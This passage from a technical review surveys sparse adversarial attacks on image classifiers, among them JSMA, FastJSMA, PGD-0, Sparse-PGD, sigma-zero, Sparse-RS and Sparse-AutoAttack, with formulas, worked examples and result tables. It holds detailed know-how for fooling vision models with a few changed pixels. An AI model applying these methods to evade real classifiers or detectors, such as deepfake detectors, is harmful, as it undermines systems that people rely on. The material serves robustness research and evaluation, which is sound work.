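Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and Sᵢ = 0 otherwise

For an attacker who plans to decrease features, the two conditions swap signs.

In practice JSMA scores pairs of features, adding their a values and their b values before applying the rule. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, explain that the conditions are too strict for single features. For example, a feature with a = 3 and b = 1 scores zero on its own because raising it also helps the other classes. If it is paired with a feature that has a = 1 and b = −2, which scores 2 on its own, the pair has a = 4 and b = −1 and scores 4.

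This difficulty can arise with logits but not with probabilities. Probabilities add up to one, so any increase for the target class is matched by an equal total decrease for the others, and bᵢ = −aᵢ. The score is then aᵢ², and the best pair is the two features with the largest positive aᵢ. JSMA therefore reduces to ranking features by gradient and taking the top two, which an attacker can do by sorting, without comparing any pairs.

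At each iteration, JSMA computes the Jacobian at the current image, picks the best pair of features and changes both by a fixed amount θ, normally enough to push them to the end of their range. Features that have reached the end are no longer candidates. The attack stops when the network outputs the target class, when it reaches the iteration limit, or when no candidates remain. On handwritten digits, it produced the target class 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the features on average, or about 32 of 784 pixels.

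The score contains slope but not room. A nearly white pixel can rank first, use up part of the budget and hardly move.

Wiyatno and Xu removed the need to choose a target class. Their untargeted variant lowers the output for the true class and stops at any misclassification. When it increases features, it uses the score for decreasing them, and vice versa. At each iteration, their maximal variant compares every pair of features, every class and both directions of change. It records past changes so that it does not repeatedly increase and decrease the same feature. The figures below give the average number of features changed when the attacks increase features by the full range or, in the maximal variant, change them in either direction.

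| Variant | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, easiest class for each image | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Untargeted | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The first row makes the targeted attack look better than it is, because it uses the easiest target class for each image, and finding that class means trying all of them. The maximal variant has more options at every iteration, yet on CIFAR-10 it changed more features than either of the others. Choosing the highest score at each iteration therefore does not guarantee that the attack causes a misclassification with the fewest changed features.

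These attacks used probabilities, and defensive distillation stopped them almost completely. On the distilled networks, targeted JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of digits and 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images, because the probabilities barely responded to small changes in the input. The same attack on the logits succeeded on every image. On ordinary networks, however, the logit version changed more features per digit, 52.0 compared with 17.9.

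### A faster saliency attack

The time needed to compare all pairs of features grows with the square of the number of features. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients. It builds two artificial labels from the network's output. The suppression label lowers the entry for the current class by 1, and the excitation label also raises every other entry by 1. Backpropagating the loss for each label gives one gradient that tracks the current class and another that tracks the alternatives.

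The attack divides each of its two gradients by that gradient's mean absolute value, multiplies the suppression gradient by the number of classes N, and adds the two. It then discards features below a threshold and changes the highest-ranked pixels one at a time. Class probing repeats the attack for several likely wrong classes, each time raising the chosen class's entry in the suppression label by √N. It keeps the first attack that succeeds.

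JSMA multiplies its two terms and rejects features for which they conflict, whereas FastJSMA adds them. With 1,000 classes, FastJSMA's suppression term has 1,000 times the weight of the other. The two combined scores are therefore not mathematically equivalent, although Gao and colleagues describe them that way.

They attacked ResNet-18 networks, changing 8 pixels of each CIFAR image and 196 pixels of each ImageNet image. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. JSMA here means the untargeted form, and weighted JSMA adjusts the score to account for each class's probability.

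| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Time per image | CIFAR-100 success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 0.003 ms | 15.31% | 0.003 ms |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 ms | 45.30% | 0.75 ms |
| JSMA | 43.79% | 11.8 ms | 43.87% | 61.2 ms |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8.6 ms | 49.78% | 51.1 ms |

FastJSMA was 35 times as fast as JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 54.89% of images and took 7.9 ms per image, while choosing pixels at random succeeded on 2.97%. Both older attacks ran out of memory on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget was 0.39% of the pixels, half the share that Gao and colleagues state. They divide successes by all tested images, so their success rates are not comparable with rates computed only on images that the network had classified correctly.

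The equal success on CIFAR-10 depends on class probing, which let FastJSMA try up to ten classes per image. When limited to one class, it succeeded on only 35.2% of images. Success was 35.75% with only the suppression gradient and 30.66% with only the excitation gradient. The speed advantage is still large despite this dependence on probing. However, the experiments do not include an attack that sorts pixels by the gradient of the margin, so it is unclear how much the two artificial labels add to an ordinary gradient ranking.

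### Weighting steps instead of selecting features

All of these methods make a definite choice: at each step a feature moves or it does not. Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MS-GAGA*, tried a softer restriction in an attack on deepfake detectors, which classify pictures as real or generated. They compute a saliency map M = |∇L|, the absolute gradient, and multiply each PGD step by it:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ⊙ M

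The sign of a number times its absolute value is the number. If M comes from the current gradient, the formula therefore reduces to xₜ + α∇L, which is ordinary gradient ascent. If M comes from the unaltered image and stays fixed, the first step is still gradient ascent, but later steps combine the signs of the current gradient with the sizes of the first one.

In the four-feature example with α = 0.01, the unweighted sign step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) and the weighted step is (0.009, −0.005, 0.002, −0.001). The map shrinks the steps but doesn't select features, since all four still move and a feature would stay fixed only if its gradient were exactly zero.

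The effect of the weights also fades as the attack takes more steps. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, a feature with weight 1 can reach its limit in 3 steps and a feature with weight 0.1 in 30, so after 30 steps in a constant direction both have changed by the full ε. To keep the restriction, an attacker has to threshold the weights to ones and zeros or give each feature a limit proportional to its weight.

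Ho and colleagues tested the saliency-weighted attack separately from their other attack, a version of PGD with momentum and random resizing. The weighted attack fooled the two detectors on 43.8% and 35.1% of images, compared with 98.2% and 97.6% for the PGD version, but its images stayed closer to the originals (a similarity of 0.82 against 0.68). Smaller steps would produce this pattern, but the PGD version also searched for a suitable ε, used a different loss and adjusted the picture's contrast, so the gap does not measure the effect of weighting.

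*AdvAD* (2025) likewise weakens the perturbation outside important regions, using a map with values from 0 to 1. It also notes that saving an image with 8 bits per channel erases any change smaller than half a brightness level. Rounding can therefore unintentionally turn a soft weighting into a selection.

### Explanation maps as masks

The map in *AdvAD* comes from Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image support a classifier's answer. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps in one of the network's last layers, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and discards negative values. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a standard ResNet with 224 × 224 inputs, the last block has only 7 × 7 positions, so each covers 32 × 32 pixels. Such a map can locate a dog's head but cannot rank the pixels within it. *Let the Carrier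 Carry the Attack* (2026) uses Grad-CAM only for illustration and cautions that it does not measure the size of the attack gradient.

Integrated gradients, another explanation method, gives every feature its own score. It averages the feature's gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from the baseline. This resembles the product of slope and room, but in many attacks that distance differs from the room the attacker has to change the feature. With a black baseline, a black feature scores zero however steep its gradient, although the attacker could brighten it across the whole range.

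SHAP values, which estimate each feature's contribution with a form of the Shapley value, have a related problem. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) argues that they let an attacker change fewer pixels than gradients do, because they reflect the size of each pixel's influence. It also found that pixels of medium brightness tend to have SHAP values near zero, even though these pixels have plenty of room to be made brighter or darker.

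Explanation masks can produce working attacks. In *IWA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) ranked colour channels once by integrated gradients and changed only the top ones. Changing about 190 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 features fooled the network more than 90% of the time. They compared a version that adds features one by one against FGSM, PGD and other attacks that could change the whole image. This comparison shows that a small mask can be enough, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients give a better mask than the plain gradient.

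*DDSA* (2026), a more recent study, does include random masks. It restricted several attacks to between 40% and 100% of the pixels, again ranked by integrated gradients. PGD kept a success rate above 98% at 40% coverage, and the ranked pixels raised the loss more than random pixels did at every size. Masks this large are an easy test, however, since Niu and colleagues deleted a random half of each finished FGSM perturbation with almost no loss of success at the larger values of ε. A comparison with random pixels also leaves open whether integrated gradients improve on a plain gradient ranking.

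*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) held more conditions constant. It ran masked PGD on ImageNet images, restricting each attack to the top 5% of pixels according to one explanation method. One method, SEAMS, selects pixels that are sufficient to preserve the network's answer, whereas most of the others select pixels to which the answer is sensitive. At ε = 8/255, attacks on the SEAMS pixels succeeded 85.2% of the time on one vision transformer, the lowest rate of any method, and 56.5% on another, where it tied for lowest. Pixels that are sufficient to preserve an answer are therefore not necessarily the best ones to attack. These differences should be treated with caution because the study used 100 images, and neither 85.2% nor 56.5% is a possible share of 100.

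None of these experiments is a well-controlled test of how well explanation maps choose pixels for an attack. Such a test would run the same attack, with the same ε and number of pixels, on masks chosen by an explanation method, by the plain gradient and at random, and report success for all three.

### A ranking made once, or made again

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes a much cleaner comparison between choosing pixels by the plain gradient and choosing them at random. Its attack sorts the pixels once, by the sum of the absolute gradients of the margin over the three channels, and then works down the list. At each pixel it tries all eight ways of moving the three channels by +ε or −ε, and keeps the best one only if it lowers the margin. The attack ends when the margin turns negative or the query budget for the target runs out.

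The gradient determines only the order in which the attack tries pixels. Misleading gradients from a substitute model waste queries, but they don't make the attack accept changes that work against it. Replacing the ranking with a random order leaves the rest of the attack unchanged.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 images from each dataset with ε = 4/255 and at most 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, every order reached 100% success, but ranking pixels by the target's own gradient took 1,510 queries on average, compared with 2,220 for a random order. At eight queries per pixel, these averages correspond to about 189 and 278 pixels. On ImageNet, 20,000 queries cover only 5% of the pixels, so the order mattered more: success was 86.1% with the target's own gradients and 54.9% with a random order. Gradients from three substitute models gave success rates of 57.6% to 60.0%, and the smallest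 improvement over random order could be due to chance.

A fixed feature order becomes less accurate as the image changes. If the four-feature example includes an interaction, so that the loss rises by 0.9δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ + 0.2δ₃ − 0.1δ₄ + 4δ₁δ₂, the gradient at the unaltered image stays the same. But after the first feature moves by +0.1, the slope for the second changes from −0.5 to −0.1. An attacker who follows the original order changes the first two features and raises the loss by 0.10. Recomputing the gradient after the first change would lead the attacker to pick the third feature next, for a total increase of 0.11. JSMA and SLIDE both recompute the gradient, which requires at least one more backward pass per step.

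GreedyPixel can optionally refresh its ranking and return to the top of the list after a set number of pixels. With the target's own gradients on CIFAR-10, refreshing every 100 pixels gave 97.4% success, while ranking once and cycling through the same top 10%, or about 102 pixels, gave 50.3%. The algorithm as printed recomputes the ranking from the unaltered image, which would produce the same order every time and make the two versions almost identical. The 47-point gap suggests that the experiments used the altered image instead. Part of the gap may arise because refreshing lets the attack move to new pixels and change more than 102 in total.

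Even so, the attack did best when it continued down the original list without returning to the top, reaching a 100% success rate with both the target's own gradients and a substitute's. With the substitute's gradients, refreshing the list every 100 pixels cut success to 40.0%, probably because the attack kept returning to pixels it had already settled and ran out of queries before trying enough of the others.

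## Revising the choice of pixels during the attack

JSMA recomputes its ranking as the image changes, but a pixel it has already changed still counts towards the pixel budget, however little it contributes. Other attacks can restore such a pixel to its original value and change a different one instead. Croce and colleagues adapted JSMA to ImageNet so that each step changes the pixel with the largest total gradient and sets its three channels to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign. After up to 50 changes, VGG misclassified 42.6% of the test images. PGD-0, a version of PGD that can swap pixels throughout its run, raised this to 87.0% with the same budget, but it also took up to 2,000 steps instead of 50.

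### Why a pixel budget is harder than a fixed mask

When the mask is fixed, the attacker only has to choose values for the permitted features. Each of these features has its own range, so the allowed images form a box. A box is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two allowed images is also allowed. PGD can move through the box in small steps, and clipping returns it to a nearby allowed point whenever a step leaves the box.

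With a budget of k pixels, the attacker must also choose the support, the set of pixels to change. The number of ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image is

1,024! / (20! × 1,004!) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁴¹

Each support allows 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, colourings, even if the attacker considers only the eight colours in which every channel is 0 or 1.

The allowed set now consists of 5.5 × 10⁴¹ overlapping boxes, one for each support, and their union is not convex. For example, in an image of two black pixels with one channel each and k = 1, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it changes two pixels. An attacker moving in small steps would have to undo the first change completely before starting the second. A tiny difference before projection can also decide which pixel changes. The nearest allowed change to (0.51, 0.50) is (0.51,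 0), while the nearest to (0.50, 0.51) is (0, 0.51).

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes every attack on this problem as a search that repeatedly builds a candidate, consisting of a support and its values, and then decides whether to move to it. PGD-0 and most of its gradient-based successors always move, while random search moves only if the candidate improves the loss.

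### Stepping everywhere, then keeping k pixels

PGD-0, which *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* introduced, takes a step on the whole image and then projects:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + η · g / ‖g‖₁)

Here g is the gradient of the loss at xₜ, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, and η is the total change that the step spreads over the image. The rule contains no sign function, so features with larger gradients move further. The projection P works as follows:

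1. Clip every feature to the valid range.
2. For each pixel, compute φ = Σ(y − x)² − Σ(y − z)², summed over its channels, where x is the original value, y the value after the step and z the clipped value.
3. Keep the k pixels with the largest φ and restore all others to their original values.

For a pixel that needed no clipping, φ is the squared size of its change. Clipping makes the ranking depend on the step size. The four features in the earlier table have values (0.95, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90) and gradients (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, −0.1). With k = 2, the last two offer the largest first-order gain. If the step changes each feature by exactly its gradient, the φ values are 0.088, 0.090, 0.040 and 0.010, so the projection keeps the first two, which can hardly move. With a step twenty times as long, the φ values are 1.80, 1.99, 5.76 and 2.79, and the projection keeps the last two. For very long steps,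 φ is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient times the room the feature has to move. This may be one reason why PGD-0 uses large steps. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set η so that the average feature moved by 0.5 before projection.

Short steps also make it hard to replace a pixel. The projection measures every change from the original image, so a pixel that has moved by 0.8 has a φ of 0.64 even if its gradient has fallen to zero. A new pixel that moves by 0.1 has a φ of 0.01 and cannot replace it. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) report that PGD-0 is very likely to get trapped in a local maximum.

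The main test of PGD-0 used 20 steps, 10 random restarts and 1,000 images from each of two datasets. On handwritten digits, it was the strongest attack at budgets of four pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it was nearly as strong as CornerSearch, a slower attack that tests the eight extreme colours of every pixel separately and then combines the most effective changes at random. On another CIFAR-10 network, which classified 88.4% of unaltered images correctly, PGD-0 reduced accuracy to 7.0% and CornerSearch reduced it to 2.2% by changing up to 10 pixels per image.

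PGD-0 did worse on larger images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it fooled the network on 39.3% of 89 images when allowed to change 100 pixels, compared with 64.0% for CornerSearch. However, it was much faster, taking 13 seconds per image instead of 953.

### Keeping a score for every pixel

Sparse-PGD separates places from values. It writes the perturbation as δ = m ⊙ p, where p holds a proposed change for every feature in the image and m is a mask that switches on k pixels. The attack also keeps a continuous score s for each pixel. In each iteration, one backward pass supplies the gradients for three updates:

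p ← Π(p + α · sign(gₚ))

s ← s + β · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖₂

m ← 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores, 0 for the rest

Only the first line uses the sign. The sign suits the values because each has its own limit, as in FGSM. The score update divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, which preserves the relative sizes of its entries.

Computing gₛ takes a trick, because a small change to a score has no effect on the mask until that score overtakes another. Zhong and Liu use the hard mask in the forward pass, so the network always sees an image with at most k changed pixels. In the backward pass, they replace the mask with sigmoid(s), a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. With g now standing for the gradient at the altered image, this gives

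gₛ = (Σ g · p) × sigmoid′(s)

where the sum runs over a pixel's three channels and sigmoid′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The sum is the first-order gain from applying the pixel's proposed change. Pixels outside the mask have gradients and proposed changes too, so their scores can rise until they enter it.

Suppose four single-channel pixels have scores (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2) and k = 2, so the mask contains the first two. Let the proposed changes be (0.5, 0.4, 0.5, −0.3) and the gradient (0.2, −0.1, 0.6, 0.1). The products are (0.10, −0.04, 0.30, −0.03), which makes the third pixel the most promising. With β = 0.25, the scores become (0.38, 0.17, 0.33, −0.22), and the third pixel replaces the second in the mask.

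Sparse-PGD has two variants that update the values differently. The projected variant uses gₚ = g ⊙ m, so only the values of the k pixels in the mask change. The unprojected variant uses gₚ = g ⊙ sigmoid(s). Since the sigmoid is always positive and the update keeps only the sign, the scores have no effect on this update, which is an ordinary sign step on every feature. With α = 0.1, the values in the example become (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, −0.3) in the projected variant and (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, −0.2) in the unprojected variant. The third pixel therefore enters the mask with an updated value only in the unprojected variant.

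The projected variant improves the pixels in use but leaves the others with values that may be random or out of date. The unprojected variant updates the values for every pixel, but it relies on a gradient computed while most of those pixels were unchanged.

The scores can also shift over many iterations without changing order, which leaves the mask unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the network still classifies the image correctly, Sparse-PGD redraws all the scores at random and keeps the values.

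Zhong and Liu tested the attack on 15 CIFAR-10 networks with k = 20 and up to 10,000 iterations. On every network, the better variant reduced accuracy more than PGD-0. For example, on one network trained against L2 attacks, the unprojected variant reduced accuracy to 8.5%, while PGD-0 reduced it to 22.5%.

They also conclude that Sparse-PGD is always the strongest white-box attack, but one of their ImageNet results contradicts this. On a 100-class subset with k = 200, the two Sparse-PGD variants reduced the accuracy of a network trained against Sparse-PGD to 78.0% and 77.8%, while SAIF, an older attack that also separates the mask from the values, reduced it to 69.0%.

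### Moving a whole shape

The same method can place a shape instead of scattered pixels. The attack keeps a score for every possible position and stamps the shape at the positions with the highest scores. In the backward pass, the gradient for each position is the sum of the mask gradients of all the pixels the shape would cover there.

Zhong and Liu combined this with a limit ε on each feature, so the attack takes ordinary sign steps within a region that can move during the run. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-34 that classified 83.0% of the images in the 100-class subset correctly. With the projected variant at ε = 8/255, a region shaped like the letter "A" and covering 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 3.8%. A circle of 208 pixels left accuracy at 47.2% at the same ε and 9.0% at 64/255. The smaller region needed much larger changes, as the first-order formula for masked attacks predicts.

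### Penalising the number of changes

Sigma-zero has no fixed budget. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, make the number of changed features part of the quantity that the attack minimises:

max(margin, 0) + 1 (while the answer is correct) + (1/n) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + c)

The last sum is a smooth approximation of the count, with c = 0.001 and n the number of features. Changes of 0.5, 0.03 and 0.001 contribute 0.996, 0.474 and 0.001 to it. A true count would give each change 1 but provide no gradient. While the network classifies the image correctly, the attack mainly lowers the margin. Once the network misclassifies it, the first two terms are zero and the attack reduces only the count.

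The smooth count alone left many tiny changes spread over almost the whole image, so each iteration also removes small changes:

1. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, move against it by the current step size, and clip to the valid range.
2. Reset every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
3. Raise τ if the network is now wrong, and lower it if the network is still right.

The step size starts at 1 and shrinks during the run. The threshold starts at 0.3, and each adjustment is 1% of the step size. The attack keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changed features.

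This method uses no gradient sign either. Dividing by the largest entry preserves the proportions between features, and the threshold then selects features by the size of their change after clipping. In the four-feature example, the first step produces changes of 0.05, −0.10, 0.22 and −0.11, and the threshold removes all of them. If the gradient stays the same, τ falls to 0.22 after eight steps, and the third feature, which has the largest product of slope and room, is the first to be kept.

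Cinà and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps and counted colour channels rather than pixels. The table gives the median number of channels each attack had to change. FMN is a fast gradient attack, and the Brendel-Bethge attack here starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original.

| Network | Sigma-zero | FMN | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hardened against L∞ attacks | 11 | 26 | 16 |
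| CIFAR-10, hardened against L1 attacks | 32 | 52 | 34 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

These medians include images that the network misclassified without any attack. Those images count as needing no changes, so the medians are lower than they would be over correctly classified images alone. On the ImageNet network, sigma-zero took 1.2 seconds per image and the Brendel-Bethge attack took 232.

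In a second experiment, sigma-zero stopped as soon as it found a perturbation within a given budget. It was compared with Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and, except on ImageNet, PGD-0. It had or tied for the highest success rate in 22 of 26 combinations of network and budget. On one ImageNet vision transformer with a budget of 100 channels, it succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for the better variant of Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS had only 2,000 queries, a fifth of the number in its own main experiment. But with pixel budgets and 10,000 iterations, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that sigma-zero did much worse than the standard ensemble on hardened CIFAR-10 networks.

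### A soft mask that adds up to k

The sigmoid in Sparse-PGD's backward pass treats each pixel separately, so the soft mask can add up to far more than k. Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast LapSum*, use a soft mask whose entries always add up to exactly k. The entry for pixel i is

uᵢ = F((sᵢ − b) / t)

where F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 (the cumulative Laplace distribution), t is a temperature that sets how gradual the transition is, and b is a threshold shared by all pixels. The method solves for the one value of b that makes the entries add up to k. With scores (2, 1, 0, −1), k = 2 and t = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the mask is (0.89, 0.70, 0.30, 0.11). At t = 0.05 it is almost exactly (1, 1, 0, 0).

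Because all pixels share the threshold b, raising one pixel's score raises b and lowers the entries for the other pixels. The backward pass therefore compares each pixel's estimated gain with a weighted average of the gains of all pixels, in which pixels with scores near the threshold have the most weight. A pixel's score increases only if its gain is above that average.

As in Sparse-PGD, the forward pass uses the hard top-k mask and the backward pass uses the soft one. The attack stores the new colours as unrestricted numbers and passes them through a sigmoid, which keeps them in the valid range without clipping. It lowers the margin with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size. Fast LapSum does not apply a sign function, but Adam's first step is almost exactly a sign step.

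Antczak and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that both of their networks classified correctly. They allowed up to 500 steps and three restarts, and checked success after rounding each image to 8 bits per channel.

| Network and budget | Fast LapSum | Sparse-PGD | PGD-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 10 pixels | 11.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| ConvNeXt, 100 pixels | 78.6% | 47.0% | 20.3% |
| ResNet-50, 10 pixels | 24.5% | 15.5% | 4.8% |
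| ResNet-50, 100 pixels | 92.6% | 66.3% | 48.2% |

The gaps are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the new mask. Fast LapSum also uses a different optimiser and way of storing colours, and its step size for the scores was tuned separately for each network. The step limit was also a twentieth of the one in Sparse-PGD's main experiment.

The "fast" in the name refers to solving for the threshold b. The older LapSum method defines the same mask but solves for b more slowly. On ten photographs with 2.35 to 2.99 million pixels each, both versions fooled the network on the same four images with a budget of 1,000 pixels and the same eight with 2,000. The new solver made the mask computation 6 to 17 times as fast and the whole attack about twice as fast.

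### Swapping pixels at random

Sparse-RS uses no gradients, only the class scores that the network returns. It starts with k random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour. It then repeats three operations:

1. Choose some of the changed pixels at random and restore them.
2. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
3. Compute the margin of the new image, and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.

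The search swaps fewer pixels at a time as the run progresses. With k = 20 and the CIFAR-10 settings, it swaps three at a time for the first 50 of its 10,000 queries and only one towards the end. This lets it explore widely at first and makes it less likely to disturb a good combination later.

Random swaps may seem hopeless with 5.5 × 10⁴¹ possible supports, but the search doesn't need the best one. Croce and colleagues analysed a linear model whose features are all either 0 or 1, with the search swapping one feature at a time. The expected number of queries needed to find k features that all rank among the best m of d is less than

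(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With d = 50,176, k = 50 and m = 5,000, this comes to about 3,000. Measuring the effect of every feature separately would take about 50,000 queries. The result applies only approximately to a neural network, and only close to the image, where a linear model fits the network.

The main experiment gave Sparse-RS 10,000 queries per image. With 50 pixels on ImageNet, ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8% of images under Sparse-RS and 81.2% under PGD-0. With 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS and PGD-0 produced error rates of 85.7% and 68.7% on a network trained against L2 attacks, and 81.0% and 72.7% on one trained against L1 attacks. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made VGG misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly, and half of these images needed no more than 25 queries.

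PGD-0 performed worse than random search, even though it uses gradients and random search doesn't. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the discrete structure of the allowed set, which is poorly suited to continuous optimisation. Random search can jump directly from one set of pixels to another, and it keeps the current image if the jump fails, whereas PGD-0 can move to a worse image. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how PGD-0 uses the gradient than about whether the gradient contains useful information.

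### Why the standard test combines three runs

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs the unprojected variant of Sparse-PGD, then the projected variant, then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each. An image counts as broken as soon as one attack succeeds, and the later attacks skip it. Zhong and Liu chose this order based on the attacks' speed and success rate. They left out the adaptive step sizes and momentum of the original AutoAttack because neither helped with pixel budgets.

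Each row of the table shows one network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set under attack with k = 20. The network in the last row was trained on Sparse-PGD examples with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness.

| Trained against | No attack | PGD-0 | Unprojected | Projected | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
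| L∞ attacks | 87.4% | 25.2% | 15.6% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| L2 attacks | 90.6% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| L1 attacks | 80.7% | 39.8% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| PGD-0 | 90.0% | 61.1% | 37.9% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Each of the three runs is the strongest single attack on at least one of the hardened networks, and they fail on different images. The L∞ network's accuracy was 6.1% under Sparse-RS alone and 5.3% under the ensemble, so of the 10,000 test images, the Sparse-PGD runs broke about 80 that Sparse-RS had missed.

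The ensemble needs a lot of compute on robust networks, where many images reach the last run. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each of the two Sparse-PGD runs uses up to 30,000 forward passes per image and the Sparse-RS run up to 10,000, for a total of up to 70,000. With the network in the last row, the ensemble took 148 minutes on 1,000 images, about as long as running its three members separately.

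The last two rows show that testing against a single attack can be misleading. The network trained against PGD-0 had 61.1% accuracy under that attack but only 4.5% under the ensemble. The network trained against Sparse-PGD had more than 80% accuracy under both variants, but random swaps reduced this to 61.8%. Zhong and Liu attribute this gap to gradient masking.

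## How far the gradient can be trusted when a few pixels change a lot

The gradient can mislead a sparse attack even on a network without gradient masking, because it describes the effect of very small changes, while a pixel budget allows very large ones. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, Hon Ming Yan and Chun Pong Lau derived a bound on the resulting error, measured how well the gradient predicted the effect of real pixel changes on 17 networks, and used their findings to design an attack.

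### The error in a full pixel change

Suppose an attack changes one pixel by v, a list of three channel changes, and let gᵢ be that pixel's part of the gradient of the margin. The linear estimate of the change in the margin is gᵢ · v, the sum of each channel's slope times its change. Yan and Lau prove that

|true change − gᵢ · v| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2

where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the change and λ is the pixel's curvature, the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as its colour changes. The true change is the total of all the slopes along the path from the old colour to the new one. A fraction t of the way along, the slope can differ from its starting value by at most λt‖v‖. The average of t over the path is one half, which gives the 2 in the formula.

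No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most 3 and the error is at most 1.5λ. Under a limit of 8/255 per channel, the error is at most about 0.0015λ. Removing that limit makes the largest possible change about 32 times as long and the largest possible error about 1,000 times as large. A smaller pixel budget doesn't reduce this error, because the bound applies to each pixel separately.

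Suppose that raising a single-channel pixel by v from a value of 0.2 changes the margin by −0.5v + 0.8v². The initial slope is −0.5 and λ is 1.6. If the pixel rises by 0.03, the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.0150, and it actually falls by 0.0143. Turning the pixel white requires v = 0.8. The gradient then predicts a fall of 0.40, but the margin rises by 0.112. The error is 0.512, the largest the bound allows.

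A second pixel with the same starting value changes the margin by −0.2v + 0.05v². Turning it white lowers the margin by 0.128, compared with the 0.16 predicted from the gradient. The gradient ranks the first pixel higher, although only the second one helps the attacker.

The bound guarantees that adding a pixel will lower the margin only if the pixel's predicted gain exceeds its largest possible error. It guarantees that one pixel will lower the margin more than another only if its predicted gain is larger by more than the sum of their largest possible errors. Where the curvature is high, no pixel may meet either condition. Sparse-PGD and PGD-0 always move to the new image, so they have no guarantee of progress in that case.

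Yan and Lau use a simple model to show how much an uninformative gradient can slow an attack. In a CIFAR-10 image, 50 of the 1,024 pixels each lower the margin by the same amount, and the others have no effect. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs at least ten of the helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient contains no information about which pixels help, an attack that moves at every iteration, whether or not the margin falls, needs around 70 million iterations to select ten of them at once. An attack that swaps one pixel at random, and keeps the swap only if the margin falls, needs about 300. It can collect the helpful pixels one at a time because it never swaps a helpful pixel for a useless one. In a real network, pixels interact and the gradient is rarely useless, so the difference is much smaller.

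The proof also assumes that the slope changes gradually. Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which make the slope jump at certain points. Yan and Lau did not estimate λ for any network. The bound therefore explains how the gradient can fail, but how often it fails has to be measured.

### Testing the predictions

Yan and Lau compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects of adding and removing pixels, using images that their search had reached within its first 1,000 steps and that the network still classified correctly. In the table below, the first column of results is the correlation between the predicted and true change in the margin when the attack adds a pixel. The next two are rank correlations, which show how well the gradient orders the pixels by their true effects. The last column shows how often the sign of the gradient picks the best of a pixel's eight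 extreme colours (12.5% by chance).

| Networks | Predicted and true change | Order of pixels to add | Order of pixels to remove | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, nine hardened against L∞ or L2 attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
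| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
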